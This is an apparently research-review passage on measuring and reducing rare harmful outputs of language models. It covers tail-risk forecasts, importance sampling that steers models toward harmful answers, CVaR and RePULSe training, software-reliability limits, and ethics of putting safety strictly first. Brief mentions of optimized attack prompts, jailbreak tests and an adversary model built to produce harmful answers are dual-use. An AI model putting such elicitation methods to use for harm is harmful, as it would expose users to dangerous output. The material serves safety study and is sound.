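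All these forecasts assume that the test queries and later queries come from the same distribution and differ only in number. This assumption is plausible for a stable product with good records of past use. It fails if attackers adapt to the model or people start using the model for something new. The forecasts also apply to only one trained model, so a developer who retrains has to repeat the measurement.

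### When the forecast is too low

In *Training Agents to Fail Predictably*, Schwarzer and Niekum (2026) tested the same forecasting method on real user prompts marked as toxic. They measured the probability that a model's answer would begin with an offensive word. The method's forecast of the highest probability was too low for all eleven models, which ranged from 270 million to 32 billion parameters.

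Jones and colleagues trace the forecast errors to three causes. The first is chance variation in the test sample, which usually makes the forecast too high and may be why they overestimated more often than they underestimated. The second is that the true tail may curve away from the straight line, in either direction. The third, and most dangerous, is that real use may include a rare kind of query that the test set happens to lack. In one of their experiments, specially optimized attacks made up 0.32% of prompts, so a test set of 44 prompts usually contained none, while a deployment set of 891 usually contained at least one. This can happen even when both sets come from the same distribution, and no method of drawing the line can correct for a kind of query that is missing from the test set.

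Rather than change the forecast, Schwarzer and Niekum therefore fine-tuned the model so that its highest scores in large sets of prompts would lie close to the line fitted to small sets. In their two main experiments, this reduced the squared forecast error by factors of about 60 and 14 and lowered the worst risk. The largest model they trained had 8 billion parameters. They warn that training against a risk score can make the score a worse measure of the real danger.

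### Making rare failures easier to sample

The forecast needs an elicitation probability for each query, and measuring a small one by repeated sampling takes many samples. *Estimating Tail Risks in Language Model Output Distributions* (Angell, Singhal and colleagues, 2026) tested five open models on 313 harmful requests without any jailbreak. When Llama-3.1-8B always chose its most probable words, it answered 1.6% of the requests harmfully. Over 10,000 randomly sampled answers to each request, it gave at least one harmful answer to 74.0% of them. Qwen2.5-7B also started at 1.6% but reached only 63.9%, so two models that look equally safe in a test with one answer per request can differ when many people ask the same thing.

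To avoid collecting 10,000 answers per request, Angell and colleagues use importance sampling. They alter the model's internal activity so that it gives harmful answers more often, sample from this altered version, and correct for the change:

estimated probability = average of h × (P_original / P_altered)

h is 1 for a harmful answer and 0 for any other, and the fraction compares how likely the original and altered models are to give the answer. Suppose the altered model answers harmfully half the time, and each of these answers is 5,000 times less likely from the original. The estimate is then 0.5 / 5,000, or 1 in 10,000. A sample of 500 answers from the altered model would contain about 250 harmful ones, while 500 from the original would probably contain none. In the experiments, importance sampling matched ordinary sampling with 10 to 20 times fewer answers.

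Angell and colleagues also found that rewording a request, even without trying to attack the model, could change the probability of a harmful answer by several orders of magnitude, so an accurate estimate for one wording is a poor guide to the risk in real use. They combined estimates for many requests with extreme value theory to predict the risk from new requests.

Other methods leave the model unchanged. Liu, Didier and colleagues (2026), in *Weighted Ensemble Sampling for Rare-Event Estimation in Language Models*, start many answers and use the model's internal activity to regularly shift computing time toward the unfinished ones that seem most likely to end in the rare event. *Quantifying Behavioral Tails in Black-Box Language Models* (2026) presents a method for testers who can't see inside a model. The method estimates how often prompts from a specified distribution cause a behavior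 and describes the most dangerous kinds of prompt. *Estimating Rare Events in Language Models with Proper Evaluation* (2026) suggests using precise estimates for individual queries as inputs to the forecasts of Jones and colleagues.

These methods reduce the amount of sampling needed, but the result still depends on choosing realistic queries and recognizing harmful answers. Schwarzer and Niekum point out that deliberately producing many severe failures can itself be dangerous, especially if the model can act outside the test. These methods also don't make rare bad training runs easier to find, because developers have no comparable way to make a bad run more likely and then correct for having done so.

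### Limits known from safety engineering

Engineers met the same problem decades ago with software that controls aircraft and nuclear plants. Littlewood and Strigini (1993), in *Validation of Ultra-High Dependability for Software-based Systems*, cite a requirement for civil airliners of less than one catastrophic failure condition per billion hours of operation. A system that just met this requirement would still have about a 10% chance of at least one such failure in a fleet of 1,000 aircraft over 30 years. The numerical requirement excluded software faults. Littlewood and Strigini thought this exemption unreasonable, but doubted that anyone could show that complex software met such a target.

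Butler and Finelli, in *The Infeasibility of Quantifying the Reliability of Life-Critical Real-Time Software*, calculated how long a direct test would take. They considered a system with a one-in-a-billion chance of failing during a 10-hour mission, which means an average of about 10 billion hours between failures:

| Copies tested at once | Expected time until the first failure |
|---|---|
| 1 | 1,141,550 years |
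| 10 | 114,155 years |
| 100 | 11,415 years |
| 10,000 | 114 years |

One failure would still give only a very rough estimate of the rate.

Fixing faults as they appear doesn't solve the problem, because the most frequent faults show up first and each later one takes longer to find. Littlewood and Strigini mention data from large systems where about a third of the faults each caused an error only about once in 5,000 years of operation. Butler and Finelli took a program whose failure rate had fallen with each repair and assumed that the trend would continue. On that assumption, the program would have needed 23 repairs to reach the target, and finding the last fault alone would have taken about 340,000 years. An attempted repair can also introduce a new fault.

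Language models are easier to test in one respect, because developers can run many copies in parallel. Butler and Finelli note that very low failure rates become measurable if a system receives few inputs in real use and testers can run it much faster. People already send language models billions of queries a day, so collecting the roughly 3 billion answers without a failure needed to show a failure rate below one in a billion would be expensive but conceivable.

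Judging the answers would be harder. An automated judge that wrongly flagged one harmless answer in 10,000 would produce 300,000 false alarms in three billion answers, and people would have to check them without overlooking a real failure. The test inputs would also have to match future use closely enough to include the rare situations that cause failures. Even at a failure rate of one in a billion, a model that answers several billion queries a day would fail several times a day.

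Littlewood and Strigini also asked how much other evidence could help. Suppose an observer knows nothing about a system except that it has run for t₀ hours without failing. Under one standard way of representing this ignorance, the chance that it runs for another t hours is:

P(no failure in the next t hours) = t₀ / (t₀ + t)

If an observer starts with no strong belief about a system's reliability and sees it run for some time without failure, the chance that it will run equally long again without failure is only 50%. For even odds of surviving a billion hours, the observer would need to have already seen a billion hours without failure. Anyone who accepts a shorter test is relying mainly on their prior belief, which needs its own justification.

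A proof can provide some of the evidence that a system is reliable, but it applies to a formal description of the system, which may not match the system in real use. Having separate teams write several versions of a program has limited benefit because the versions tend to fail on the same difficult inputs. Combining different kinds of evidence raises confidence, but Littlewood and Strigini think it falls far short of demonstrating a rate of one failure in a billion hours. According to *Software Reliability and the Misuse of Statistics*, IEC 61508, an international standard for safety-related electronic systems, also recognizes that such low failure rates are hard to demonstrate by statistical testing.

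A developer's past success is weak evidence too. If a development method has produced n acceptable products in n attempts, and an observer had no earlier opinion about it, the chance that the next one will be acceptable is:

P(next product is acceptable) = (n + 1) / (n + 2)

The formula also applies to training methods. After five good runs, the next run still has a 14% chance of being bad, and after 59 good runs the chance is 1.6%. Littlewood and Strigini thought even this estimate was optimistic, because it assumes that every new project is similar to the old ones. AI developers usually change the data, the model size or the training algorithm between generations, so a long record of safe models may include only one run of the method they are about to use.

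## Can training target the worst outcomes directly, and what does that cost?

Developers can train a model to avoid its worst outputs by giving the lowest-scoring ones most or all of the weight in training. In experiments on small language models, this improved the worst scores, usually with little or no loss in average reward. By itself, this method doesn't make bad training runs rarer.

Each training run updates a model using only that model's outputs, without information about how other runs would turn out. Suppose that ordinary training always produces a model that answers 1% of requests harmfully. A method that targets the worst outputs lowers this rate to 0.1% in 19 runs out of 20, but in the remaining run training becomes unstable and the rate rises to 10%. The average rate falls to about 0.6% and most runs produce a much safer model, but one run in 20 produces a model that gives harmful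 answers ten times as often as before.

### How CVaR training works

The usual target is CVaR, the mean score of the worst fraction α of outcomes. For training, researchers write it as a maximum:

CVaR(α) = max over t of: t − E[max(t − X, 0)] / α

X is the score of one output and t is a trial threshold. The expectation is the average amount by which outputs fall short of t. Suppose a model's answers are distributed like the runs of the invented method A, with 95% scoring 92 and 5% scoring 30. For α = 10%, t = 80 gives 80 − 0.05 × 50 / 0.1 = 55, t = 92 gives 61, and t = 100 gives −11. The maximum is 61, the same CVaR as before, and it occurs at t = 92, the 10% quantile.

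Training can adjust t and the model's weights together. The threshold rises when less than a fraction α of outputs fall below it and drops when more do, so it settles at the quantile q. A batch of N outputs with scores R then changes the weights in proportion to:

(1 / αN) × sum over outputs with R ≤ q of (R − q) × ∇ log P(output)

The last factor is the direction that makes an output more likely. Since R − q is never positive, the update makes low-scoring outputs less likely, with the strongest effect on the lowest-scoring ones. Every other output gets a weight of zero. With 400 outputs and α = 5%, only 20 affect the update directly, so learning is slow.

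*Efficient Risk-Averse Reinforcement Learning* (Greenberg, Ghavamzadeh and colleagues, 2022) used a simulated maze to show that learning can also stop altogether. An agent gets 16 points for reaching a target and loses a point per step, up to 32. On the short route, a guard appears in 20% of episodes and takes 32 points on average. The short route has the higher mean score, but the long route has the higher 5% CVaR, which is the mean score over the worst 5% of episodes.

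With standard CVaR training, the agent never learned to take the long route. It took that route in up to half of the episodes in a batch, but those episodes were never among the worst 5%, so training didn't use them. In most batches, the agent reached neither the guard nor the target in any of the worst episodes, and each scored −32. R − q was then zero for all of them, so the update was zero too. Greenberg and colleagues call this "blindness to success". Larger batches don't help, because they make it even less likely that a successful episode will be among the worst 5%.

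The remedy has two parts. Training starts with α = 100%, so that the agent learns from its successes, and lowers α gradually over the first 80% of the run. It also oversamples difficult conditions, such as episodes with a guard. When training only lowered α gradually, the agent learned the short route. When training only oversampled, the agent failed to learn from its successes. With both, it learned the long route.

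In a driving simulation, the combined method reduced the average cost of the worst 1% of episodes by 28% compared with the baselines. Standard CVaR training did worse on this measure than training that ignored risk.

### Worst prompts and worst answers

*Risk-Averse Fine-tuning of Large Language Models* (Chaudhary, Dinesha and colleagues, 2025) adapted the gradual schedule to reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), which trains a language model to get high scores from a reward model. The models continued the openings of film reviews, Wikipedia comments and web texts, and earned rewards for positive or non-toxic continuations. For the lowest-scoring continuations in each batch, training maximized the average reward minus a penalty for drifting from the starting model. For film reviews, training used the whole batch of 128 at first and only the worst 40% by the end.

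Since each batch mixes many prompts, the lowest scores come largely from hostile openings. The "worst outcomes" here are therefore mostly the worst prompts, and the tail scores below are averages over such prompts. Each column compares one run of ordinary RLHF with one run of the risk-averse version:

| Measure | Film reviews, GPT-J (6 billion parameters) | Web texts, GPT-2 (117 million parameters) |
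|---|---|---|
| Tail reward | −1.51 → −1.11 | 2.44 → 2.83 |
| Mean reward | 1.01 → 1.24 | 4.29 → 4.58 |
| Perplexity (lower is better) | 22.1 → 23.0 | 147 → 155 |

The mean reward rose along with the rewards in the tail, but the models became slightly worse at predicting ordinary text. On film reviews, training on the worst 20% instead of the worst 40% raised the mean reward from 1.57 to 1.76 and perplexity (higher means worse prediction) from 46.3 to 48.6. Ordinary RLHF maximizes the reward minus the drift penalty, so a model can get a higher reward by drifting further. The higher perplexity suggests that further drift explains part of the gain.

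Chaudhary and colleagues also trained GPT-2 with three seeds per method. The tail gains on the two toxicity tasks were 0.36 and 0.27, at least five times their standard errors. The gain on film reviews was larger, at 0.72, but varied so much between seeds that it could be due to chance (p ≈ 0.12). The risk-averse models had better average tail scores than models trained with the other methods tested, including supervised fine-tuning and Quark, which trains a model to unlearn unwanted behavior.

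A different objective targets the worst answers to each prompt. *Risk-Conditioned Fine-Tuning of Large Language Models* (Liu, Wu and colleagues, 2026) applies CVaR to these answers and makes α an input to the model, so an operator can choose after training how cautious the model should be. A small network predicts the threshold t for each prompt and α. The separate parts that feed α into the model add about 1% to its parameter count, and training takes about 8% longer than with the earlier risk-averse method.

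They trained a 70-million-parameter model at values of α from 10% to 90% and tested it at values in between, with further experiments on models of up to 8 billion parameters. The baselines included separate models trained with the earlier risk-averse method at a fixed α. The table gives averages over five seeds, with higher scores better:

| Task | Scored on | Fixed α = 10% | Fixed α = 90% | Adjustable α |
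|---|---|---|---|---|
| Avoiding harmful answers | Worst 20% | 8.48 | 5.57 | 8.54 |
| Avoiding harmful answers | Worst 80% | 9.14 | 8.74 | 9.19 |
| Positive film reviews | Worst 20% | 0.66 | 0.29 | 0.67 |
| Positive film reviews | Worst 80% | 0.79 | 0.89 | 0.90 |
| Avoiding toxic text | Worst 20% | −0.105 | −0.292 | −0.105 |
| Avoiding toxic text | Worst 80% | −0.086 | −0.094 | −0.083 |

Training at 10% instead of 90% greatly improved the worst fifth on all three tasks. The results for the worst 80% give a rough idea of how average performance changed, though they leave out the best fifth. By that measure, performance fell only on film reviews, by 0.10, which is well within the noise given standard deviations of about 0.25.

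The film review scores are also inconsistent. If the worst 20% average 0.29 and the worst 80% average 0.89, the 60% in between must average (0.8 × 0.89 − 0.2 × 0.29) / 0.6 = 1.09, but the scores are probabilities and can't exceed 1. The harmlessness results are better evidence, and they show no downside to targeting the worst outcomes.

### Hard questions

Targeting the worst outcomes can directly raise the average when those outcomes are wrong answers to hard questions. In *RiskPO*, Ren, Jiang and colleagues (2025) trained a 1.5-billion-parameter model on math problems, giving extra weight to the lowest fifth of scores and no weight to the highest fifth. Because each answer is either right or wrong, they scored questions in bundles of five to get a wider range of scores.

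The most common method, GRPO, compares several answers to the same question, so the model learns nothing when all of them are wrong. The model also tends to settle early on a few ways of answering. Ren and colleagues put more weight on low scores, which kept the model's answers more varied. On the training data, their method had almost the same mean reward as GRPO but better results in the lower tail.

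Their model averaged 46.65% on six math benchmarks, compared with 40.41% for GRPO and 43.87% for the next-best method. About 4.4 of the 6.2 points gained over GRPO come from eight questions across two 30-question contests. Scores on such short contests vary a lot even without retraining, so the size of the gain is uncertain, but accuracy rose on all six benchmarks.

This result may not apply to safety. A right answer to a hard question raises the average as much as any other, but a model can avoid harmful answers by refusing more requests, including harmless ones. A score that measures only harmfulness wouldn't show how many harmless requests the model refused.

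### Failures that training never samples

Ordinary reinforcement learning can directly make a bad answer less likely only if the model gives that answer during training. Training samples, like tests, usually miss very rare answers, and selecting the worst tenth of the samples doesn't help if none of the samples contain the bad answer. Training on similar answers may still make it less likely, but nothing guarantees this.

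Zhao, Brekelmans and colleagues (2025), in *Reducing the Probability of Undesirable Outputs in Language Models Using Probabilistic Inference*, therefore train a second model to find bad answers. Their method, RePULSe, aims to sample answers in proportion to:

P(answer) × exp(−β × reward)

P is the main model's own probability, so the search favors bad answers that the main model might give. With β = 1, an answer with a reward of −5 gets about 22,000 times as much weight as an equally likely answer with a reward of 5. Training then raises the main model's average reward as usual and lowers the probability of the bad answers the search found. The second model keeps learning as the main model changes.

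In a toy test with one prompt and two-token answers, Zhao and colleagues could calculate the total probability of offensive answers exactly. Ordinary reinforcement learning reduced it quickly at first and then hardly at all. RePULSe kept reducing it and reached a much lower level, with nearly the same average reward.

RePULSe was also tested on instruction-following models with 135 million and 1 billion parameters, using ten seeds for the smaller model and five for the larger. The baselines included two standard reinforcement learning methods, versions that penalized low rewards more heavily, and a version of RePULSe without the second model. At low rates of bad answers, RePULSe had a better tradeoff between average return (reward minus a drift penalty) and bad-answer rate than the baselines. It also appeared to resist an automated jailbreak attack better, although that test covered only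 ten prompts.

The drawback is mainly computing time. Sampling from two models takes about twice as much computation per update, so RePULSe got half as many updates in these comparisons. This made little difference when training was nearly finished. With a weaker drift penalty, where the models still had much to learn, RePULSe fell far behind baselines trained for twice as many updates. A capable second model would also be dangerous if someone stole it, because its purpose is to produce harmful answers.

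### Low scores and real harm

All of these methods depend on a reward model to identify the worst outcomes. In one example from Chaudhary and colleagues, a review opens by calling a film awful and its plot stupid. The risk-averse model continues the review by writing that the acting was fantastic and that the reviewer would watch the film over and over. This raises the score from −2.99 to +0.69, but the review no longer makes sense.

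When training concentrates on the lowest-scored answers, the reward model's mistakes in scoring them matter more. Suppose 1% of a model's answers are harmful and the reward model gives equally low scores to another 2% that are harmless. If training targets the lowest-scored 3%, two thirds of the answers it suppresses will be harmless.

Zhao and colleagues counted an answer as bad only if its reward was below −5 or −7, depending on the models. Nonsense and irrelevant answers also tended to score low. The strict limit excluded most of them, but it also missed some harmful answers. Liu and colleagues used a separate language model to compare answers for safety, and its judgments mostly matched their main results. They left human evaluation to future work.

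### Differences between runs

Few papers on these methods report whether the methods make results vary more or less between training runs. Chaudhary and colleagues trained models with three seeds per method. The tail scores of their risk-averse models varied more than those of ordinary RLHF on film reviews (standard deviations of 0.51 and 0.37) and Wikipedia comments (0.058 and 0.027), but less on web texts (0.053 and 0.077). None of these differences is statistically significant, because with three runs per method one standard deviation would have to be more than six times the other. Detecting a doubling reliably would take about 18 runs of each method.

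In *Beyond Rewards in RL for Cyber Defence*, Bates, Hicks and Mavroudis (2026) trained agents to defend a simulated computer network. The score is the number of computers an attacker controls, so lower is better. They compared several reward functions, with 25 runs for each, rather than training on CVaR. They then measured both the spread across runs and the worst 5% of each trained agent's episodes.

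In the simpler of two simulators, the best reward function gave a point when no computer was compromised and took one away when all of them were. With it, the attacker controlled 2.00 computers on average and 2.16 in the worst 5% of episodes, compared with 6.21 and 6.52 for a detailed reward function that penalized each compromised computer and each costly action. Penalizing only total defeat worked worst, at 10.29 and 10.90. As the defense improves, total defeat becomes rare and the agent stops getting feedback, much as ordinary reinforcement learning stops sampling bad answers.

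The best reward function still had a rare bad run. On a network of 50 computers where the defender moved first, 24 of the 25 training runs with this function produced an agent that never lost a computer. The average loss over all 25 runs was 0.81 computers, so the remaining agent must have lost about 20. The detailed reward function never produced an agent that lost no computers, and its average loss was 6.71.

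Measuring each agent's worst episodes and then averaging over agents hides such a run. Across all network sizes with the defender moving first, the worst 5% of episodes averaged 0.63 compromised computers, barely above the overall mean of 0.61. An interquartile range across runs would not reveal it either, since 24 of the 25 results are identical.

In the more realistic simulator, the mean and the tail favored different reward functions:

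| Reward function | Mean computers compromised | Mean in the worst 5% of episodes |
|---|---|---|
| Point for keeping the attacker contained | 1.29 | 3.11 |
| The same, with a penalty if the attacker disrupts the main server | 1.35 | 2.93 |
| Simulator's detailed default | 1.41 | 2.02 |

Bates and colleagues recommend simple rewards tied to the goal, and the average scores support this. But agents trained with the default reward function did much better in their worst episodes. They also let the attacker disrupt the main server only 0.03 times per episode, compared with 0.28 for agents trained with the first reward function. The score counts every computer equally, so it gives no extra weight to losing the main server.

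## Should safety come strictly before performance?

Strict priority for safety gives a clear answer when a developer has to use one of several methods. It becomes unusable when the developer could also release nothing, because every method carries some risk and no level of performance can justify that risk. A fixed limit on risk keeps most of the advantages of strict priority, but small risks can still add up over many releases.

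### The rule and its axioms

Suppose that a method has a probability p of leading to the release of an unsafe model, and that its safe models have an average score of s. Under strict priority, method 1 is better than method 2 if:

p₁ < p₂, or p₁ = p₂ and s₁ > s₂

Philosophers call this lexical priority, and mathematicians call it lexicographic ordering, because dictionaries order words the same way, using the second letter only when the first letters match. Suppose a model scoring 30 in the invented example is unsafe. Method A then fails 5% of the time and method B never fails, so B is better under this ordering. B would still be better even if A's good runs scored a million, or if only one in a billion of A's runs were bad.

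A developer who puts a price on a bad run accepts some probability of one in exchange for a higher score. Shakerinava and colleagues describe someone who wouldn't accept any. Their "Safety First" axiom assumes an outcome so bad that any chance of it, however small, makes an option worse than every safe option. For all safe options x and y and every probability ε above zero:

ε × disaster + (1 − ε) × x is worse than y

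Safety First violates continuity, one of the four axioms behind expected utility. A safe 92 is better than a safe 85, which is better than a disaster. Continuity requires some gamble between the 92 and the disaster to be as good as a certain 85. Under Safety First, every such gamble is worse than the 85 if the disaster has any chance of happening and better if it has none, so no gamble is equal to the 85.

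The mathematician Melvin Hausner worked out in 1954 what remains without continuity. If preferences satisfy the other three axioms, expected utility still represents them, but each outcome needs a list of numbers instead of one, and people compare the average lists lexicographically. Hausner's theorem doesn't specify how long the lists have to be. Shakerinava and colleagues proved that two numbers are enough if Safety First holds and continuity still applies among safe outcomes. A safe outcome with utility u gets (0, u), and the disaster gets (−1, 0). For a method whose safe models have an average utility of u, this gives:

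expected utility = (−p, (1 − p) × u)

If utility equals the score, A gets (−0.05, 87.4) and B gets (0, 85). B ranks higher because its first number is higher, regardless of the second. Independence still holds, so an irrelevant alternative, such as the partner's model in the earlier example, can't reverse the ranking the way it can with CVaR.

The axiom has only one level of disaster, so a model that kills one person counts the same as one that kills a million. A developer could correct this by using the expected number of deaths as the first number. The developer could then trade the size of a disaster against its probability, but could not trade either against performance.

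### Priority, limits and penalties

Shakerinava and colleagues compare lexical priority with two more common ways to handle risk. If R is the risk and C is the cost of an option, the three approaches are:

- Constraint: minimize C while keeping R at or below a limit δ.
- Penalty: minimize C + λR, where λ is the price of risk.
- Lexical priority: minimize R, and use C only to choose among the options with the lowest R.

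In one example, an agent has to reach a target, and the shortest path crosses a dangerous area. With a penalty or a limit above zero, the agent may cut through part of the area to save time. With lexical priority or a limit of zero, it goes around. If every path crossed the area, a limit of zero would leave no solution, while lexical priority would still pick the path with the least exposure.

A limit on average risk can also make it best to choose a method at random. Suppose the average failure probability may not exceed 2.5%. Method A's 5% is too high, but a coin toss between A and B meets the limit exactly and has an average score of 86.95, compared with 85 for B alone. The toss doesn't make A any safer, so meeting the limit this way is a poor reason to risk using A. Shakerinava and colleagues prove that with lexical priority, which respects independence, there is always a best plan that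 doesn't involve chance. A developer who prefers a limit can avoid the problem by applying it to each method separately, which excludes A.

### Training with a strict order of goals

Lexical priority can also apply to a single model's goals, rather than to the choice of training method. Anthropic's constitution for Claude, published in January 2026, tells the model to generally put safety first when its aims conflict. Safety here means not undermining appropriate human oversight. A method intended to teach this priority could still fail in some training runs, so a developer would have to compare methods by how often they fail.

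Skalse, Hammond and colleagues (2022), in *Lexicographic Multi-Objective Reinforcement Learning*, developed two ways to train agents with a strict order of goals. In one, the agent estimates how much future reward to expect from each action, separately for each goal. With safety first and performance second, it chooses an action in three steps:

1. Keep the actions whose expected safety is within a small tolerance τ of the best.
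2. Of those, keep the actions whose expected performance is within τ of the best.
3. Pick one of the remaining actions at random.

The other way adjusts the agent's behavior directly. Training raises the safety score K₁ until it levels off at some value k₁, then maximizes:

K₂ + λ × (K₁ − k₁ + τ)

K₂ is the performance score. The multiplier λ grows whenever safety falls more than τ below k₁, which pushes the agent back toward safe behavior. In practice, both stages run at the same time, and the agent learns more slowly from the performance goal.

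Skalse and colleagues proved that the action-by-action version eventually reaches the best result under certain conditions. One condition is that the tolerance, τ, is smaller than any real difference in value between two actions, which developers generally can't know in advance. With a larger tolerance, the final safety score can be as much as τ / (1 − γ) below the best possible, where γ is the factor by which the agent discounts each later step. If τ is 0.1 and γ is 0.99, the loss can reach 10, a hundred times the tolerance, because small losses in safety add up over many steps.

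They tested their agents on three simulated tasks, with ten runs per algorithm. On a grid with dangerous squares, one lexicographic agent was the safest but earned no reward. Two other lexicographic agents were about as safe as the better agents trained with limits on risk, and earned more reward. In the hardest task, driving a car through a busy intersection, every algorithm's agents had about as many collisions as an agent that acted at random, although they still learned to earn more reward.

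Giving safety strict priority means picking the safest option the method can find, even if that option is very dangerous. Skalse and colleagues describe this as failing gracefully, but a developer should see it as a warning. Their algorithms also don't guarantee safe behavior during training.

In *Thresholded Lexicographic Ordered Multiobjective Reinforcement Learning*, Tercan and Prabhu (2024) study a less strict version, in which the user sets a threshold for every goal except the least important. Once a goal reaches its threshold, further improvement doesn't count. They distinguish fixed thresholds, such as arriving within 30 minutes, from slack, such as taking at most 20% longer than the fastest possible trip. Earlier algorithms for such goals sometimes failed even to reach the destination, because the equation that agents normally use to learn the value of actions doesn't hold when goals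 have thresholds. Tercan and Prabhu's algorithm instead looks for changes that improve the most important unmet goal while keeping more important goals met.

### Arguments for strict priority

Some harms seem too serious for any amount of ordinary benefit to offset. Philosophers often discuss the principle that killing an innocent person is worse than giving any number of people a mild headache. *How to Model Lexical Priority* (Smith, 2025) explains how someone could hold this view without regarding a death as infinitely bad. On this account, headaches matter only once people have taken appropriate precautions against loss of life. Likewise, a model's performance might count for nothing until its developer has taken adequate precautions against disaster. This is a good argument for requiring precautions, but it doesn't show that a developer should always prefer a slightly lower risk.

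Strict priority also makes a decision harder to change under commercial pressure. If a developer weighs bad runs against performance, people who want to release a model can argue for giving bad runs less weight, especially when a competitor is ahead, or argue that a higher score makes up for the risk. Strict priority rules out both arguments because no score can justify more risk. However, those people may instead argue for a narrower definition of failure or for fewer tests.

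Outsiders can also check a rule that puts safety strictly first more easily. An auditor needs the estimated failure probabilities, and needs the performance scores only when those probabilities are equal. To check a choice based on expected utility, the auditor would also have to judge whether the developer had valued every outcome reasonably. A fixed limit on risk is easier to check for the same reason.

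Shakerinava and colleagues concede that lexicographic goals are appropriate only when people can't trade the goals off against each other, which may be uncommon. Releasing any model already involves such a tradeoff.

### Huemer's trilemma

Huemer (2010), in *Lexical Priority and the Problem of Risk*, asks what people who give one reason absolute priority should do when they aren't sure that it applies. There are three possible answers, and Huemer argues that all of them are unacceptable. For a developer whose absolute priority is to avoid a catastrophe, they are:

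- Zero tolerance: reject every method that has any chance of causing a catastrophe. Since every method has some chance, the developer can never release anything.
- Certainty only: reject a method only if it is certain to cause a catastrophe. Since no method is, the priority never applies.
- A threshold: reject a method if the probability of a catastrophe is above a limit, and allow good performance to justify any risk below it.

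If withholding a model carries no risk, the Safety First axiom implies zero tolerance for any risk from releasing it. If withholding also carries some risk, for example because users would switch to a more dangerous model, the axiom requires choosing the less risky option, even if the two risks differ by one in a billion and the model could cure a major disease.

A threshold seems more reasonable, but it allows risks to accumulate. Suppose that the limit is 5% and a developer releases 20 models, each with an independent 4% chance of causing a catastrophe. Every release meets the limit, yet the chance of at least one catastrophe is:

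1 − 0.96²⁰ ≈ 56%

Two releases already exceed the limit, with a combined risk of 7.8%. The developer would have to reject a single project with that risk, but could take the same risk by dividing the project in two. The total would stay at 4% if the models shared the same flaw and could only fail together, but a developer can't assume that.

Thresholds violate a principle that Huemer calls "Two Rights Don't Make a Wrong". Under this principle, if each of two actions is right whether or not you take the other, then it is right to take both. This condition excludes cases where one action changes the effect of the other. For example, cutting either of two wires might defuse a bomb, while cutting both sets it off.

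Limiting the risk to each person, instead of the total, doesn't solve the problem. Huemer's example is about a soldier choosing between tactics, but the same problem can arise with AI. Suppose no user may face more than a 1 in 1,000 risk of death. This limit would allow a model that is certain to kill 5,000 of its 10 million users, if the victims were random, because each user's risk would be 1 in 2,000. Yet it would rule out a model with a 1 in 500 chance of killing one particular user.

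Huemer thinks the simplest solution is to give up absolute priority. If a catastrophe that is sure to happen has a large but finite weight W, one with probability p has weight p × W. This is the same as giving a bad run a finite penalty, and it gives consistent answers for any number of releases.

### Replies to the trilemma

*Moral priorities under risk* (Lee-Stronach, 2017) argues that strict (lexical) priority can give satisfactory guidance under risk. As Smith explains the proposal, a decision-maker ignores any outcome whose probability is below a small threshold, then applies strict priority to the rest. The threshold can depend on the stakes and the time available to decide. A developer could then ignore a one-in-a-billion chance of catastrophe while still taking a 1% chance into account.

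The drawback is that the answer depends on how finely the decision-maker divides the outcomes. Smith imagines a pile of 10 million pills, ten poisonous and the rest painkillers, and a threshold of 1 in 5 million. The chance of picking a poisonous pill is 1 in 1 million, which is above the threshold. But the chance of picking any particular poisonous pill is only 1 in 10 million, so someone who lists the pills separately can ignore all ten. Each painkiller also falls below the threshold, so someone who ignored every pill would have nothing on which to base a decision.

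An AI developer could make the same mistake in a safety report. If it disregarded any risk below 1%, it could ignore a 5% risk of catastrophe by dividing it into ten separate kinds of catastrophe with a probability of 0.5% each. Lee-Stronach suggests comparing each outcome's probability with that of the most likely outcome. At least one outcome then always counts, but Smith points out that dividing outcomes more finely can still change which ones count.

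Lee-Stronach proves in *Morality, Uncertainty* that fixed thresholds have two faults because they apply to each option without regard to the alternatives. They can permit or prohibit the same actions depending on whether someone describes them separately or together, as with the 20 releases. They also provide no way to choose between options that all exceed the limit. If a developer had to choose between a 6% and a 60% risk, a 5% limit would prohibit both equally.

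A lexicographic rule has neither fault, since it compares the available options and picks the one with the 6% risk. But as Lee-Stronach acknowledges, it gives even a slight chance of doing right more weight than any amount of certain good. A developer following it would again release nothing whenever withholding a model is even slightly safer.

Lee-Stronach instead proposes limiting how much benefits can count when they compete with avoiding a wrong. If a catastrophe counts as −100 and all the benefits of a model can never add up to more than 90, no benefit could justify a certain catastrophe, but a benefit of 10 could justify a risk of up to 10%. Avoiding catastrophe therefore has absolute priority only under certainty, and developers nearly always face risk. Defenders of this approach also have to explain why a benefit to one person should count for less because other people benefit too.

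In *Moral Uncertainty for Deontologists*, Tarsney uses stochastic dominance to respond to the complaint that any particular threshold is arbitrary. One option stochastically dominates another if it is at least as likely to reach any given level of value and more likely to reach at least one level. For example, a ticket that pays $2 if a coin lands tails dominates one that pays $1 if it lands heads.

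Tarsney's main example is a promise that someone may or may not have made. The same reasoning applies to a developer with an absolute duty not to release a dangerous model, if fulfilling that duty is the best possible outcome and violating it is the worst:

| Choice | Model is dangerous | Model is harmless |
|---|---|---|
| Withhold | Best possible outcome | 5 |
| Release | Worst possible outcome | 20 |

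If the model has a 50% chance of being dangerous, withholding and releasing it each have a 50% chance of a value of at least 20. Withholding is certain to reach at least 5, while releasing has only a 50% chance of doing so, and only withholding can lead to the best outcome, so withholding dominates. If the chance of danger is 49%, releasing has a 51% chance of reaching at least 20 and withholding has only a 49% chance, so neither dominates. Withholding therefore dominates only if the model is at least as likely to be dangerous as safe, which puts the threshold at 50%.

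But a 50% threshold is far too high for a catastrophe. Tarsney presents dominance as a minimum requirement that stricter principles could supplement. He also notes that enough uncertainty about the background value of every option can push the threshold close to zero.

Tarsney deals with repeated risks by judging each choice separately, without assigning a risk to the whole series. This removes the contradiction but allows the 56% risk. Tarsney calls another consequence extremely counterintuitive. With a 5% limit, a developer could release two models at once, each with a 4% risk, if it could also have released them separately. If the models came only as a bundle, releasing them would be one choice with a 7.8% risk, so the developer could not release them.

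Smith's own solution changes which risks a decision-maker may ignore. A risk is negligible if the outcome would be abnormal, meaning that it would need a special explanation. A fatal crash on a short drive with a sober driver and a working car needs one, such as sudden brake failure. Picking a poisonous pill at random doesn't, however large the pile. Dividing an outcome into smaller parts no longer makes the whole risk negligible, because:

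abnormality of (X or Y) = the lower of the abnormality of X and the abnormality of Y

Bad training runs are more like the pills than the drive, because if one seed in a billion produces a dangerous model, drawing that seed needs no more explanation than drawing any other. A developer could then never ignore the risk, and strict priority for safety would rule out every release after all. Smith's approach can also treat a highly probable outcome as negligible if it would be abnormal enough. Smith finds this troubling and leaves it for future work.

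### Small differences and cycles

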